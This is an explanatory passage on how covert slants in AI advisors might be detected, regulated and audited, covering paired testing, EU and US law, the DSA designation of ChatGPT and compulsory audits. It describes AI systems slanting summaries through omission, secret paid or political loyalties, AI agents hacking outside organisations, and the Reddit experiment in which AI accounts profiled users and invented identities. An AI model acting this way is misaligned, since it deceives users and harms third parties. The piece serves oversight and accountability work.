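A provider that keeps records on its servers can search for patterns across users. Suppose an advisor describes people who write bluntly 0.1 points less warmly, on a seven-point scale, than people who send the same information more politely. If the scores vary as much as in the paired test of Tom and Daniel, 200 matched pairs from one user again give a standard error of 0.106 points. One user's records would probably not reveal the slant, because the standard error is as large as the slant itself. With 200 pairs from each of 1,000 users, the standard error falls to 0.003 points, and the slant would be obvious. This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent and well matched, which would be hard to achieve with real messages. Srivastav and colleagues identify checking across many interactions as a problem for future research.

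If those summaries exist only on 1,000 separate phones, nobody can make this comparison unless the users agree to share something. Each phone could perhaps score its own summaries and send only the score, which would reveal much less than sharing the messages. The researchers would then have to trust the scoring, since they couldn't read puzzling cases themselves.

A slant against Tom in particular might exist only in Maya's account, and averaging across a million users would hide it. An investigator would need Maya's own records, which she can provide whether they are on her phone or in an account she can export. Storing them on her phone may make her more willing to keep complete records, because the provider can't read them there. But if she deletes them, or her phone keeps Tom's messages without the notes that shaped each summary, there may be no other copy of the missing records.

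Storing the model on the phone also helps outside researchers if the maker publishes the weights. They can then run the exact version Maya used, repeat her summaries with the names changed, and attach probes to the model. Without the weights, they can only compare inputs and outputs. Published weights don't include the training data, so researchers might establish that the model treats blunt writers unfairly without learning why.

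An advisor that runs on both a phone and a server can be harder to investigate than one that runs on only one of them. If Maya used Siri AI, a researcher who examined only the model on her phone could find it fair and still know nothing about the model on Apple's servers that answered her hardest questions about Tom.

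## Who is allowed to check, and what does the law forbid?

If Maya lived in the European Union, a slant in her advisor would break the EU's ban on manipulative AI only if it was likely to do somebody significant harm. Most slants against a colleague probably wouldn't be that harmful, although consumer, discrimination and data protection law cover some of these cases. European regulators can demand documents and access to models, and researchers will soon have a right to some of ChatGPT's data, but the developer can still see more than either group.

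### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The ban, in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, took effect in February 2025, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a July amendment added two further bans to Article 5 but rolled back nothing already in force. Breaking any of these bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

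*Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions that must all hold for an AI practice to be prohibited. The first is that someone sells, supplies or uses the AI system, which is true of any commercial advisor. The other three concern the technique, the effect on behaviour and the harm. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how to interpret them.

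The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Most of the Commission's examples of subliminal techniques are sounds or images too faint or brief to notice, but one is misdirection, drawing attention to some content so that a person misses the rest. A summary that leads with Tom's lateness and drops his apology might fit this example. It might also count as misleading, even though "Tom is late with the figures again" is true. The guidelines cite a ruling under consumer law that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts someone's decision.

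The technique must also materially distort behaviour, by making people appreciably less able to make an informed decision and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. This resembles the comparison with a neutral baseline, but it concerns decisions instead of beliefs. If Maya's rating of Tom fell by five points and she did nothing about it, the advisor would probably not meet this condition. It might if she told her manager to leave Tom off the next project when a neutral advisor would have led her to keep him. A regulator has to prove only that the distortion is likely, not that it has happened. Regulators normally consider the effect on an average person, but they can look at one individual when the manipulation is personalised.

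Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and it can fall on someone other than the user, so Tom's losses count as well as Maya's. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether small effects accumulate. Losing a place on one project probably isn't enough, but losing a job might be. The European Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines.

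### An unintended, a paid and a political slant

Suppose Maya's advisor describes blunt writers unkindly because of its training. The ban can apply even when nobody intended manipulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. The Commission gives the example of a system that picks up manipulative techniques from its training data. But the guidelines exclude incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. Unintended coldness towards Tom would probably fall under that exclusion. If the slant was linked to his ethnicity or sex and affected his work, discrimination law might be more useful, because it can apply without significant harm.

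A paid slant is easier to classify as manipulation. Suppose Maya is choosing between a freelance designer she knows and an agency for her wedding invitations, and the agency has secretly paid the advisor's provider. The advisor mentions the designer's one late job and leaves out ten good ones. The guidelines don't treat advertising as manipulative in itself, but Maya doesn't know she is reading an advertisement. Even so, overpaying for invitations is hardly significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits this case better, because it bans misleading practices likely to change an average consumer's decision and doesn't require significant harm. However, it protects consumers, so it probably wouldn't help if Maya were hiring the designer for her employer.

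The hardest case may be a secret political slant. Suppose someone has secretly made the advisor loyal to a party, and it makes Maya's cousin, a council candidate for a rival party, look dishonest. The intent, the concealment and the decision at stake, Maya's vote, are all clear, but the harm is not. The guidelines mention damage to society mainly as something that can compound harm to individuals, and one changed vote is hard to describe as either. The same slant across a million voters would be more serious. The EU also regulates political advertising, requiring disclosure and restricting targeting, but it is uncertain whether a slant hidden in an ordinary answer would count as an advertisement.

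Under separate rules, providers of the most advanced underlying models must address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission lists harmful manipulation among these risks, alongside cyberattacks and loss of control. Most of the relevant providers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, have signed a code of practice for assessing and reducing such risks (European Commission, 2026). These duties are much better suited to addressing a party loyalty that affects millions of users than a slant against Tom.

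No authority seems to have applied the manipulation ban to an AI advisor yet. On 29 August, the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, which concerned safety, security, copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. In September, Denmark's regulator finished its first inspections for banned AI practices, as Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced.

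Regulators can fine a company under data protection law without proof that it changed anyone's decisions. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* describes a July decision in which Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot service. The authority objected, among other things, that the privacy policy was too vague. Users could reasonably have concluded that the company was already refining its models with their conversations, when it had not yet begun to. The company had no office in the EU, but the law applied because it offered its service to people in Italy.

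### Rules in the United States

American law relies more on general consumer protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, so a paid slant would be the easiest of the three to challenge. If a company promised that ads do not influence its advisor's answers, as OpenAI has for ChatGPT, and then sold influence over them, the FTC would have a fairly straightforward case. An unintended slant would be harder to challenge unless the company had advertised its advisor as impartial. Action against a political slant would also raise free speech questions.

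Several states, including California, New York and Connecticut, have laws on companion chatbots. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that California's law, SB 243, lets people sue without waiting for a regulator. These laws may not cover an assistant that mainly summarises work email.

Schneier on Security argues that Congress should give Americans rights over their personal data, as the EU has done, and create an agency to enforce them. The essay also urges governments to require disclosure of paid endorsements in AI. Such a rule would apply directly to the wedding invitations, but not to a slant nobody had paid for.

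### Who can see what

| Who | What they can obtain | What they may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | Her chats, her visible saved notes and Tom's messages | The advisor's instructions and training data |
| Outside researchers | Answers from test accounts, records that users donate and, from 2027, some ChatGPT data | Other people's private conversations |
| EU regulators | Company documents and access to models | Records that exist only on a user's phone |
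| The developer | Instructions, training data, model internals and server logs | Records that exist only on a user's phone |

Outside researchers have the least secure position. A provider's terms of service may restrict automated queries, so a researcher who runs hundreds of paired tests could lose their account before finishing.

Researchers who want to check ChatGPT will soon be in a better position in the EU. On 31 August the European Commission designated it a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, making it the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation. OpenAI will have to assess the risks its service creates, undergo a yearly outside audit and give vetted researchers access to data, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026). Fines can reach 6% of global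 revenue. Lena-Maria Boswald of the think tank Interface expects the decision to influence what regulators require of every large generative AI system in the EU, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

These duties begin in January 2027, but they may not cover what Maya's advisor does. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, they apply to ChatGPT's search function, and an advisor can summarize Tom's emails without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but the question is unsettled. Vetted researchers can request data only for research on systemic risks, such as effects on elections or mental well-being. Other researchers have a right only to data that is publicly accessible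 on ChatGPT's interface, which would not include Maya's chats.

Regulators have stronger powers. According to the European Commission, the AI Office can ask a model's provider for information, obtain access to the model for evaluation, order the provider to reduce a risk, and have the model withdrawn. Lawfare reports that the office can also commission independent evaluations that include access to source code. But it prefers to start with informal talks. The AI Office supervises assistants whose provider also made the underlying model, while national authorities handle most others, such as one that Maya's employer built on another company's model.

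Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, including Tom, but he would struggle to because he never sees what the advisor writes about him. An employee who knew about a secret loyalty could report it through the AI Office's confidential whistleblower tool.

The public learns about a developer's own tests mostly from what the developer publishes. Google DeepMind has released its nine experiments on manipulation by Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic has released its experiment with analysts, its review of 1.5 million conversations and its auditing tool, Petri. Some of these results are unflattering to the companies' own models, which makes them more credible. But outsiders can't tell which other tests a company ran and didn't publish.

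### The Reddit experiment

Researchers who want realistic evidence of covert influence may be tempted not to tell people about the experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team secretly placed AI-run accounts in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release.

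For each post, AI models wrote sixteen possible replies, another model chose the best, and the account posted it after a random delay. Some replies drew on a model's guesses about the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier posts. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own, such as a profession. At least some of the models had instructions to disregard ethics.

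The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The lead researcher received a formal warning.

The forum's members had agreed to argue, but not to let a machine profile them or invent a life story to persuade them. They had no chance to refuse, and anyone who changed their mind because of a made-up experience may still hold the new opinion. An experiment on personal advisors would also affect people other than the user. Even if Maya agreed to receive slanted advice about her colleague Tom, he would not have agreed to risk losing a project because of it.

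Asking for consent can weaken the test, however. Warnings roughly halved an AI's influence in some experiments, so a consent form that revealed the slant could make an advisor look less influential than it is. Volunteers may also pay more attention to an AI than ordinary users do, which could make it look more influential than it is. In the experiments with analysts and sponsored books, people knew they were in a study but not what the AI would favour. In a longer study, researchers could ask people to agree to receive some unspecified misleading advice, then introduce it at a random time weeks later, when they had probably stopped looking for it. The researchers would still have to explain everything afterwards.

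The EU's AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and the European Commission describes studies of how people respond to deceptive AI as permitted and valuable. Researchers must still follow recognised ethical standards and data protection law. A separate exemption for product development does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company couldn't use it to test a slanted advisor on its customers.

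### Should independent audits be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory audits is that users and outside testers often miss a deliberate slant, and a company that profits from the slant has little reason to look for it or publish what it finds. An independent auditor with inside access could read the advisor's instructions, compare them with advertising contracts, and examine the training data.

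Cost is one objection. A paired test with a few hundred message threads is cheap, but searching a large model's training data is expensive. A yearly audit could also become outdated within weeks if the provider changed the model. A small developer would find the expense harder to bear than OpenAI would. The Digital Services Act limits this problem by imposing its strictest duties only on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But that threshold would exempt an advisor that one employer supplies to its staff from those duties, even though the employer may have more reason than OpenAI to care what Maya thinks of Tom.

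Privacy is a more difficult objection. An auditor needs the original messages to see what an advisor leaves out, and Tom never agreed to let a stranger read his. Making Apple keep logs of Siri's answers for auditors would also remove one of the system's main protections. Auditors could use invented accounts and records from volunteers instead, but they would miss some slants that arise only from real histories.

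Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and publishing details of their defences could help someone plant a slant that evades those defences. Confidential audits with a public summary would largely solve this, though the public would have to trust the auditor. That trust is harder to justify if the company chooses and pays the auditor, which is a reason to have a regulator appoint the auditor instead.

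These objections seem weakest against a limited audit of widely used advisors. Auditors would review the standing instructions, commercial agreements and records of changes to the model, and run paired tests on invented accounts after each major update. They wouldn't need to read anyone's private messages. Such an audit might well catch a paid slant. But someone would have to examine Maya's records, at her request, to find a slant that existed only in her account, and a regulator may not think one colleague's place on a project is worth the effort.
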